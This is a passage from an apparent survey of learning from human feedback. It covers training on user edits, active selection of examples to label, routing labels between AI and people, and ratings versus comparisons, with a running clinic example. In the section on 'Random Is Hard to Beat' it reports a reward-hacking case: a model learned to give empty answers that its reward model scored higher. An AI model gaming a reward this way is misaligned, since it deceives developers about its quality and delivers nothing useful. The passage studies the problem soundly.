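In each case, halving the error takes about four times as many edits. Imitation is therefore the natural choice when people correct fully, and DPO when they correct partly and coverage is good. But nobody at the clinic could calculate γ or the coverage in advance. The theorems also only give numbers of edits that are sufficient, and a method may need far fewer.

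### PRELUDE and its simulated writer

Misra and colleagues took their test tasks from PRELUDE, which Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. In PRELUDE, an assistant summarises documents or turns notes into emails for a user with hidden preferences. GPT-4 plays the user, whose preferences depend on the document's source. For example, news articles should be retold as playful stories for young children, and Wikipedia pages as bullet points. The assistant is not told the source. GPT-4 first checks whether each draft matches these preferences, and edits it only if it doesn't. Without this check, GPT-4 edited every draft, even those that already matched.

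Gao and colleagues did not train the assistant on the edits. Their method, CIPHER, keeps a written description of what the user seems to want:

1. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
2. A language model merges these into one description, and the assistant follows it when writing the draft.
3. If the user edits the draft substantially, the language model writes a short explanation of the edit, and CIPHER stores it for later.

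Fine-tuning a separate model for each user would be expensive, and Gao and colleagues add that it might undo the safety properties the developer tested for in the original model. A description is also easy to inspect. If CIPHER generated a sentence from the nurse's edit saying that the clinic never wants patients to phone, she could read and delete it.

Across 200 documents, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant that knew the true preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%. Two simpler methods that inferred one general preference for all documents led to 20% and 35% more editing on summaries than no learning. An edit can therefore mislead an assistant that applies it in the wrong context. For example, the nurse's short, plain opening may suit a reminder about a scan but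 not a letter of condolence.

### Strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues instead fine-tuned the assistant, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from a simulated user, this time Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters. They did this once with a strong user, which corrected a draft for every preference on its list, and once with a weak user, which corrected it for only a random selection of those preferences. For the nurse's draft, a weak user might have replaced the instruction to ring and left the stiff opening.

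The team trained one model by imitation, one by DPO, and one on a weighted sum of the two losses. A fourth method switched between these three models during the test. It tried each of them and increasingly used the one whose drafts had needed the least editing. The test lasted 200 rounds, always with the strong user, and the team repeated it with three random seeds. The scores are average edit distances divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better:

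| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation behaved much as the theory predicts. On summaries, it reduced editing by over 40% when it learned from full corrections, but by almost nothing when it learned from partial ones. DPO did better than imitation on partial corrections in both tasks, although for summaries the difference was small compared with the variation between seeds.

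The theory does not explain why DPO did worse than the untrained model when it learned to summarise from full corrections. The simulated user made 1.08 changes for every word in the draft. Misra and colleagues report that models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the team cut off these repetitions before scoring. But the models trained on both losses also did this, and they produced the best summaries.

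A more likely explanation is that the DPO loss controls only the gap between the two replies' probabilities, as Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *StalePO*. Training can widen the gap while making both replies less likely, and the lost probability then goes to other text, which may be worse than either. Adding the imitation loss counteracts this by keeping the corrected reply likely. This would fit the drop from 1.08 to 0.21, though Misra and colleagues did not test the explanation.

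Adding the losses was not always best. With the weak user's emails it scored 0.49, no better than doing no training, while DPO alone scored 0.34. The team chose the weight between the losses by how well the model predicted held-out edits, and they suspect this was a poor guide to how much editing its drafts would need. Switching never came first, because it has to use the worse models in some rounds, but it was never far behind the best method, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know how fully people will correct drafts.

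The main pattern held when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the test. On summaries, DPO trained on full corrections still did worse (0.97) than no training (0.85). However, Qwen produced all the training edits.

### Do people edit like the simulation?

Misra and colleagues used no human editors in their experiments and recommend a human study as future work. Gao and colleagues ran a small check with people they knew. Seven of them compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs they preferred CIPHER's summary to that of the best rival method. Three others edited summaries and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's as to those of the assistant that knew the true preferences. But the researchers told these participants which style to prefer, so the check supports the ranking of the methods but does not show that an ordinary person's edits reveal a stable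 preference.

Later work has criticised the PRELUDE tasks. *PREDICT* (2024) found only a weak link between how well a method inferred the preferences and how good its writing was, and attributed this to the metrics, the editing process and the choice of preferences. It introduced a replacement, PLUME, in which the user is still a language model, GPT-4o, but the assistant learns from texts the user has written. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) then measured how much knowing the true preferences improved the writing on each benchmark. For emails, the improvement was 0.62 points on PRELUDE and 2.91 on PLUME, so PRELUDE's emails leave much less room for a good method to stand out. Researchers still use PLUME's tasks, for example in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026).

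The most direct comparison with people comes from *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), which ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people, who had to make summaries suitable for children or busy managers. In the simulation, after a single correction, summaries from both learning methods needed less editing than those produced without learning. With people, only one method improved over the ten summaries, and the eight participants in that group seemed to have just cut sentences. When the summary was for children, people's finished versions were a little over half as long as GPT-4o's.

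Participants also rated each summary before editing it, so Gröner and Chiou could check whether edit distance measures dissatisfaction. The correlation was −0.32, so the ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in how much people edited. This weak correlation is a problem for learning from cost, and for any experiment that uses edit distance to decide which method is best, including those of Gao and Misra.

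### Drafts that people leave alone

People often leave a draft alone even when they could improve it. Of the 46 participants who spent a plausible amount of time on Gröner and Chiou's task, 16 made no change to the first summary, which the assistant had written without knowing their preferences. The researchers inferred that these participants weren't taking the task seriously and excluded them. That is reasonable in an experiment on learning from edits, but a clinic would still have to serve the third of its staff who made no changes. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion. They made so many fewer and smaller edits than expected that the researchers dropped their plan to analyse edit distance and recorded only whether each writer had changed anything.

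When the nurse sends a flawed draft unchanged, the harm depends on how the developer interprets the lack of edits. Under imitation, the draft becomes an example of a good reply. Under the cost reading, it gets a perfect score, and reinforcement learning will train the model to produce more drafts like it. DPO learns nothing from it, because the preferred and rejected replies are identical and their terms in the loss cancel. This protects DPO from the nurse's inattention, but also prevents it from learning from good drafts that she deliberately left alone.

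The theory of Misra and colleagues does not account for such users. If the staff never edited anything, every reply would have a cost of zero, and the clinic's current model would count as ideal. The weak user is more realistic, but it chooses at random which flaws to fix, so over thousands of drafts it corrects every kind. A real nurse may always fix a wrong time and never fix a stiff opening. The clinic would then have no edits from which a model could learn to write better openings, whatever the training method. Nurses and doctors may also overlook a serious error in a draft, in which case their approval is wrong as well as uninformative.

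### Edits that are not about quality

The nurse made two changes, each with an edit distance of four words. Removing "Kindly be advised that" was a lasting improvement. Replacing the instruction to ring was necessary only because the phone line had failed, which the assistant couldn't have known. All three readings treat both changes as lessons about how to write, so a model trained on that morning's edits might keep discouraging phone calls after the line is working again. Edit distance also ignores how serious a mistake is. Changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams counts as one word, while removing the stiff opening counts as four.

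A correction can also become outdated when the clinic replaces the assistant. Dhaipule and colleagues at Amazon wanted to improve a translation model using thousands of human corrections of translations by older, much weaker systems. Translators tend to repair a draft instead of starting again, so their versions kept much of the old systems' wording. Most were worse overall than the new model's own translations, though better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide.

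The team trained the new model on 24,000 corrected English-to-Hindi translations, and an AI judge checked the model's translations on seven points. Imitation raised the share that passed all seven by 1.8 percentage points, while DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. The team's method, StalePO, lowers the probability of both the old draft and its correction, but lowers the draft's more, and keeps the new model close to its own translations. StalePO raised the share by 14.9 points, and professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a gain of 13.8 points.

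Dhaipule and colleagues had kept only the Hindi corrections that improved style or punctuation. With 10,000 unfiltered corrections from English to Turkish, the gain was 4.6 points. The Hindi translations also became less accurate. The share that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points when the judge assessed them and by 3.5 points when the translators did. A company may accept that loss for product descriptions, but a clinic that used past edits to make its letters friendlier would have to check that the doses were still right.

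## Choosing which examples people label: theory and experiments

If the nurse labels 50 of the clinic's 5,000 messages at random, and 1% of all messages mention a dangerous combination of drugs, there is a 60% chance that she will see none of those. Active learning, in which an algorithm picks the messages, works as a loop:

1. A model predicts the label of every unlabelled message.
2. A selection rule estimates how useful each label would be and picks a batch of, say, ten messages.
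3. The nurse labels them.
4. The developer retrains the model on all the labels collected so far, and the loop starts again.

The loop repeats because each label changes how useful the others would be. Once the nurse has labelled five messages about the failed phone line, a sixth would teach the model very little. Small batches account for this better than large ones, but the developer has to retrain the model more often and the nurse has to wait each time.

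### Selection rules

Uncertainty sampling picks the messages whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence. If p is the predicted probability of a yes, the usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 when the model is certain. The rule takes little compute because it needs only one model's predictions. But it scores each message separately, so a batch of ten may contain ten versions of the same question.

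Diversity sampling avoids this by spreading the labels over the whole collection. Typically, a program turns each message into a list of numbers, so that similar messages get similar lists, then groups the messages into clusters and takes a few from each. On its own, diversity sampling wastes labels on clusters the model already handles well, so developers often combine it with uncertainty sampling.

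Neither rule takes into account why a prediction is uncertain. More labels help if the model has seen too few examples, but not if people themselves disagree about the answer. Expected information gain tries to tell these cases apart by comparing several models. The clinic could train four reward models on the same data from different random starting points and have each predict the chance that a receptionist will prefer reply A to reply B. The value of asking her is then:

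gain = H(average of the predictions) − average of the four H(prediction)

| The four predictions | H of the average | Average H | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

When the predictions are split, two models predict that she will choose A and two predict B. Suppose all four are equally credible beforehand. If she chooses A, the two models that predicted A become nine times as credible as the others, so their combined share rises from 50% to 90%. The uncertainty about which side is right falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, an information gain of 0.53 bits.

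When all four models predict 0.5, her choice fits them equally well, so it isn't evidence for one over another. They all predict that receptionists are divided on this pair, so the uncertainty comes from differences between people. Uncertainty sampling would treat this pair the same as the one the models split on, because the average prediction is 0.5 for both.

The calculation can identify a useful label only when the models disagree. Four models trained without any messages about blood thinners may all predict 0.5 when given one. Four models with the same bias toward long replies may all predict 0.9 and be wrong. In both cases the calculated gain is zero, although a label would be very useful.

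### Choosing the kind of question as well

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) used information gain to choose both what to ask about and the form of the question. They worked with simulated robots that cause side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Their program clusters similar situations, asks about each cluster, and then asks more often about the clusters where the answers differed most from its predictions.

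The program also chooses between formats such as approvals, corrections, rankings and demonstrations. It favours formats that the person is likely to answer in, that take little effort, and whose answers the model has learned to reproduce well. It adds a bonus for formats it has rarely tried.

In four simulated tasks, this method avoided damage as well as or better than the rival methods, one of which used the same rule for formats but picked the situations at random. Among single formats, corrections prevented side effects with the fewest answers, though a person had to watch the robot constantly. Approvals needed many more answers but worked considerably better when combined with corrections. This suggests that a clinic could ask for a few detailed corrections of the assistant's actions and fill in the rest with quick yes/no answers. But Anand and Saisubramanian assumed that feedback is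 always immediate and accurate, and they left a study with real users to future work.

### Early gains in preference training

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) applied the active learning loop to DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. In each round, the model wrote pairs of answers to a large set of prompts, a rule picked 128 pairs, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each. The team then retrained the model from its starting point on all the labels so far. They used two models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, one to complete film reviews and the other to summarise Reddit posts.

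Their recommended rule is almost the opposite of uncertainty sampling. It picks the pairs that the model ranks most confidently, measured by the gap between the two answers' DPO scores, to find confident mistakes, because these change the model most. If the gap is two points, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.88 when the model has ranked it wrongly and 0.12 when it has ranked it correctly. A pair with no gap always has a weight of 0.5. Judging by this weight alone, confident pairs change the model more on average than pairs with no gap only if the model ranks more than half of the confident pairs wrongly, which is most likely early in training.

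The results fit this account. Muldrew and colleagues repeated each experiment nine times, and GPT-4 also judged the finished models. With 256 labels, the active method's film reviews beat those of the original model 82% of the time, compared with 76% for random selection. Random selection needed 512 labels to reach 84%. With 768 labels, the active method led by only 2 points, 90% to 88%. For summaries, its lead was 4 points at 512 labels.

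After the first 128 labels, there was no clear difference on either task. This is the cold start problem, where a selection rule needs a model that has already learned something about the task. The DPO score measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, so before any training every score is zero and the rule cannot rank the examples at all.

*CoAct* (2026), which proposes a way for people and AI to share preference labelling, includes the confidence rule among its baselines but describes it as picking the least certain pairs. Muldrew and colleagues picked the most certain pairs, so a result for one version may not apply to the other.

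### A test against random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gains hold for newer models. It used online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and a judge labels pairs of them. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO score. The comparison method picked pairs at random.

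The team trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions, and ran each setting three times. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. The same judge labelled the training pairs and later compared the finished model with the starting model. The team separately measured how training changed the model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

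Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate. Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. A few of the combinations show how much the results varied:

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
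|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 points | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62% | 64% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The large drops in benchmark accuracy come from runs where the model collapsed. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, answers got shorter until all 16 sample answers were empty. The win rate still rose above 70%, because the reward model scored empty answers higher than the starting model's. This is reward hacking, and it shows why a selection rule needs a better test than the judge's own win rate.

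Oh and colleagues see fewer collapses as the one benefit of active selection. This benefit is clearest for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where random selection led to collapses with two judges and active selection did not. But when Gemma-2B learned to follow instructions under the Skywork judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by over 9 points on average with either method. With the DeBERTa judge on the same task, the only collapse was that of Llama-3.2-3B under active selection. Three runs per setting are too few to show that active selection makes training safer.

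Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model also took longer with active selection, at 181 seconds compared with 9 seconds without it. This is a strong objection to active selection when an AI judge supplies the labels, since the developer could buy more labels instead. It matters much less when a doctor has to spend ten minutes on each label, although active selection would still have to reduce the number of labels needed.

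Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the model's own fresh answers are already informative, and because modern models need only a little steering. The number of labels may also explain part of the difference from the earlier results. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, while the later study's settings (625 training steps, 64 pairs per step, each pair used four times) imply about 10,000. The advantage Muldrew and colleagues found shrank between 256 and 768 labels, so it could easily be gone by 10,000.

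The study covers models up to 7 billion parameters, two sources of prompts and one active method, so it doesn't rule out gains from diversity sampling or from choosing examples on which models disagree. It also used no human labels. Its authors state most of these limits. The result is still a good reason for developers to try random selection first when training on comparisons, and to ask anyone selling a selection method how it compares with random selection.

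### When the important examples are rare

Google's report on unsafe advertisements is evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe how their team at Google Ads trained small language models to recognise unsafe ads such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of the ads people see.

The method combines uncertainty and diversity sampling. A language model first labels a large collection of ads from a written description of the problem. A program then clusters the ads labelled clickbait separately from those labelled harmless, and finds where the two sets of clusters overlap. There it picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels for experts to judge. If there are too many pairs, it prefers those that cover more of the collection. At least half of the experts' labels go into training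 and the rest into testing, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters when one answer is very common. Two reviewers who each call 95% of ads harmless without looking at them would agree on 90.5% of the ads but have a kappa of 0, where 1 means perfect agreement.

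The comparison models learned from about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The other models learned from roughly 400 expert labels on an easier task and 250 on a harder one. The figures below show each model's agreement with the experts.

| Model | Task | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
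| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model's accuracy improved by 55 to 65%, while the smaller model's barely improved but required far fewer labels. All the models agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with one another (about 0.8). These experiments reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 250 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in Google's products, for which the report gives no detailed results.

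The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from active learning, because its two groups differed in which ads people labelled, who labelled them, and how many were unsafe. The team did not train a model on expert labels for randomly chosen ads, or on a balanced selection of the crowd's labels.

The quality of the labels probably explains a good part of the result. Krause and Chang found that the crowd's labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so a model trained on the crowd's labels learned a noticeably different standard from the one in the test. They report that they need expert agreement above 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably.

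The rarity of unsafe ads must also have contributed. About 5% of the ads in the crowd's data were unsafe, compared with about 40% in the experts' data. A random sample of 400 ads from ordinary traffic would contain fewer than four clickbait ads, which is hardly enough to learn from, whereas the selected set contained about 160 unsafe ads. With so few labels, some method of finding rare examples was therefore essential, but a simpler one might have been enough. For example, the experts could have labelled a random half of the ads that the first model called clickbait and a similar number of the others.

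The test ads came from the same selection process as the experts' training ads. This probably favoured the models trained on the experts' labels, because their training data contained the same kind of borderline case as the test. The scores may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary ads, most of which are easy to classify.

Even so, the report is consistent with the DPO results. In preference training, the model can learn something from almost any pair of answers to a prompt, so random selection is hard to beat. In a search for rare cases, a random example is nearly always another harmless one. The clinic therefore has a much better reason to select examples if it wants the assistant to recognise messages about dangerous drug combinations than if it wants replies to sound kinder.

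### Sending only the hard examples to people

Instead of leaving the unselected examples unlabelled, a developer can have an AI model label them. This is called routing, since each example goes either to the model or to a person. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a version for preference data in which the AI's own labels help to find its mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers.
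2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice.
3. The program keeps the labels with strong support and reverses those that the scores strongly contradict. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between, beginning near the contradicted end.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the best-supported AI labels, then repeats the process. The final reward model labels the whole dataset.

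This can work because a reward model learns the patterns that most of its training labels share. If GPT-4o usually chooses the accurate answer but chose the inaccurate one in a particular pair, the reward model is still likely to score the accurate answer higher.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, one of conversations (HH-RLHF) and one of summaries (TL;DR). They ran it on a quarter of the training data and used human labels for 6% and 7% of the full datasets, respectively. They measured how often a reward model agreed with human preferences on new pairs. Agreement rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with the method on the conversations, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. Reward models trained on the fully relabelled datasets reached 91.8% and 89.6%.

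The team also trained language models with DPO on the resulting labels. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare these models' answers with those of a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
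| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

At Lambert's prices of about a dollar per human label and a cent per AI label, labelling 40,000 pairs would cost about $2,800 with 6% human labels, compared with $40,000 with only human labels. Xu and colleagues think their method beat using only human labels because it filtered out some of the noise in those labels. Another possible explanation is that an AI judge prefers answers from a model trained partly on AI labels. Xu and colleagues did not ask people to compare the finished models.

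The method's advantage over random human labels comes partly from repeating each human label several times in the training data and leaving out doubtful AI labels. Without these two features, targeted human labels raised agreement on the conversations only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds. With them, agreement reached 87.7%. Xu and colleagues describe the random group only as a mixture of human and AI labels, so random selection might have done much better with the same two features. Human labels were still necessary, since the method reached only 75.7% without any.

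Routing is weakest where the AI makes the same mistake consistently. If GPT-4o always preferred longer replies, the reward model would learn this preference and strongly support the wrong labels. Those pairs would then look easy, so no person would see them. Xu and colleagues guard against a serious mismatch by having people check a small sample of the best-supported labels, less than 0.1% of the data. This check may reveal that the AI has misunderstood the whole task, but it could easily miss a bias that affects one type of message. A clinic that used routing for replies about medicines would need to check many more of the pairs that look easy.

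### The costs of selection

The examples an algorithm selects are a biased sample. If the clinic counts how many of the 50 selected drafts contain a mistake, it will probably overestimate the assistant's error rate, because the rule selects difficult cases. The count could also be too low if the rule missed a whole type of message. The nurse could avoid both problems by also labelling ten randomly chosen drafts and using only those to estimate the rate. Ten drafts give a very rough estimate, but she could label more random drafts every month.

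The bias can also affect the trained model. Suppose 40% of a classifier's training ads were clickbait, and it gives a new ad a 50% chance of being clickbait. If only 1% of real ads are clickbait, a standard correction multiplies the odds by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds:

corrected odds = 1 × (0.01/0.99) / (0.40/0.60) ≈ 0.015

The corrected chance is therefore about 1.5%. Without this correction, the classifier would raise far too many false alarms. The correction still assumes that the clickbait in the training data is typical, which isn't true when a rule picks borderline ads for labeling.

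Selected examples are often harder for people too. A nurse may recognise a booking request in two seconds but need a minute for an ambiguous message about side effects. She is also more likely to mislabel the ambiguous message, which makes her label less informative. A fair test would therefore give both methods the same amount of human time. Muldrew, Oh and their colleagues instead gave them the same number of labels from an AI judge.

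Cold start is a smaller problem when a language model can already label examples roughly, as in the work on ads and in *RLTHF*. The clinic's new travel service has 30 labelled messages, and a general language model could probably sort the rest well enough to start the loop. If it couldn't, the clinic would do better to start with random messages from different clusters, because uncertainty estimates from a model that can't sort messages about travel vaccines would be little use.

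Labels may also suit only the model they were selected for. Active learning selects examples that the current model finds difficult, and the clinic's next assistant may have different weaknesses. The nurse's labels would still be correct, but they might cover messages that the new assistant handles easily and leave out those it gets wrong. The corrections of old translations that Dhaipule and colleagues used had a similar problem, since they fixed mistakes that a newer model no longer made. None of these experiments tested whether a second model learned as much from the selected labels as from a random set. If the clinic expects to replace its assistant every year, it has one more reason to have the nurse label some messages chosen at random.

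## Experiments with annotators: rankings, ratings and cheap labels

People's ratings often disagree with their comparisons, unlike those of a simulated user. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the answers in pairs, picking the better one or calling them equal. Four workers judged each item. The team then converted the ratings into comparisons, counting an answer rated 5 as better than one rated 4.

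The human workers' verdicts differed between the two formats on 59.4% of the pairs. Only 14% of pairs were reversals, where the two formats produced different winners. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time. GPT-3.5, which judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, gave different verdicts on 58%.

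It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is due to the format, because different workers used each format and workers also disagree within a single format. One worker's choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting some ties as half a match. Still, the two formats agreed on only 41% of pairs, not much more than the 33% or so expected by chance given their shares of ties and wins.

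Bansal and colleagues looked for biases that could explain the conflict. The contradictory pairs tended to be closer in quality, with an average gap of 1.3 rating points compared with 1.6 for the consistent pairs. Workers' written explanations also suggested that people attend to different things in each format, such as an answer's density or accuracy, but this evidence is anecdotal. The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, as published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, limits the claim to one comparison, and the body of the paper describes density as having the opposite effect.

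The team also tested how the choice of format affects a finished system. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged these answers against a stronger model's, using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

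| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Each evaluation format favoured the model trained on that format, but by very different margins. The model trained on comparisons was clearly ahead when evaluated by comparisons. In the other test it trailed by only 0.7 points, which is well within chance for 553 instructions. It had also learned from nearly twice as many labels.

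### The same items in two formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used the same people, as well as the same items, for ratings and comparisons. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each type of painting, scored 150 works from 1 to 5 on aspects such as brushwork and composition. Two days later they compared pairs of the same works. The team converted the scores into wins, losses and ties for those pairs and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Agreement was 0.37 for the comparisons and 0.31 for the converted scores. The specialists used the scale very differently, with average scores from 2.3 to 3.65, and comparisons remove that difference.

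The comparisons took 108 hours in total and the ratings took 7. A single comparison took about as long as a single rating, but each specialist compared 612 pairs to rank 50 paintings. The ratings also supplied the fixed points that comparisons lack. When the team calculated scores from the comparisons by two statistical methods, the results differed by 0.28 points on average. Adding a few ratings on which the specialists agreed reduced the difference to 0.16.

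Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, found a larger difference with crowd workers. They hired 420 people to compare pairs of answers to search questions on seven points, such as which answer was easier to follow. In a smaller test, workers scored single answers on the same seven points, using a four-step scale. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha for the comparisons was only 0.19, but rose to 0.41 after the team removed roughly the least reliable quarter of the workers. For the single-answer scores, it was 0.21 after the same correction. The correction inflates both figures, because the team judged workers' reliability by how well they agreed with each other.

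Because people can agree and still be wrong, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) created differences in quality on purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 did 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one lawyers either compared two versions or scored each one against a detailed checklist written by legal experts. The lawyers preferred the intended better version in 67% of comparisons, while the checklist scores favoured it only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a checklist score 4.7 minutes. However, "better" only means that Claude was instructed to make that version better, and the checklists may measure something else. On about three quarters of the criteria, versions of different intended quality got the same points.

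Comparing had a small advantage in translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge pairs of translations of similar quality. Alpha was about 0.24 when they simply chose the better translation, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they marked the errors in one translation at a time. It was highest when they marked errors in two translations side by side, at 0.25 and 0.36 for the two language pairs. The team estimates that choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors.

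Seeing outputs side by side also helps when people give scores. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators scored between one and four translations at once. They spent less time per translation when they saw two instead of one, and three gave the best combination of speed and consistency. A clinic that needs to know which draft replies are good enough to send could show three together and ask for a score for each. One reading would then give both a ranking of the drafts and a way to tell which meet that standard.

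Agreement depends at least as much on what people judge as on the format. Kappa was 0.71 in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), where the criteria mostly determined which output was better, and 0.53 in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), where crowd workers compared screen designs. The clinic can expect its staff to agree more about whether a reply gives the right opening hours than about whether it is kind.

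None of these experiments collected yes/no labels on the same outputs, so the case for such labels still depends mostly on theory. The closest evidence is a pilot in *IntelliAsk* (2026), where annotators scored research questions from 1 to 5. Over 85% of the scores were 1 or 5, so the annotators were nearly giving yes/no answers already. Where that happens, a clinic would lose little by replacing the scale with a yes/no choice.

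### What $1,000 buys

The table gives the measured time, agreement and price per label, and the number of labels that $1,000 would buy. For the lawyers, it uses $125 an hour, the rate at which Yang and colleagues valued most of the lawyers' time.

| Label, task and year | Time | Agreement | Price | Labels for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd comparison, search answers, 2025 (Gienapp and colleagues) | 14 seconds | 0.41 | 7.8 cents | 12,900 |
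| Crowd rating, same task | – | 0.21 | 12.4 cents | 8,000 |
| Crowd yes/no label, same task (estimate) | – | – | up to 12.4 cents | at least 8,000 |
| Specialist's comparison, paintings, 2026 (Zhao and colleagues) | 21–28 seconds | 0.37 | – | – |
| Specialist's rating, same task | 12–46 seconds | 0.31 | – | – |
| Lawyer's comparison, legal work, 2026 (Yang and colleagues) | 1.9 minutes | 66% | $4.00 | 250 |
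| Lawyer's checklist score, same task | 4.7 minutes | – | $9.85 | 100 |
| GPT-4o comparison, search answers, 2025 (Gienapp and colleagues) | – | below 0.2 with people | 0.4 cents | 236,000 |

The estimate for yes/no labels assumes they cost no more than ratings, because annotators do the same reading but make a simpler decision. The times for paintings cover five aspects at once. The 66% for lawyers is how often one lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the others.

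Each crowd worker read a pair once and then answered seven questions about it for 54 cents, or about 8 cents per answer. The clinic would pay more per answer if it wanted only one verdict per pair, because it would still have to pay for the reading. The price would be between 8 and 54 cents. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), workers earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or about 30 cents per comparison. At that price, $1,000 buys about 3,300 comparisons.

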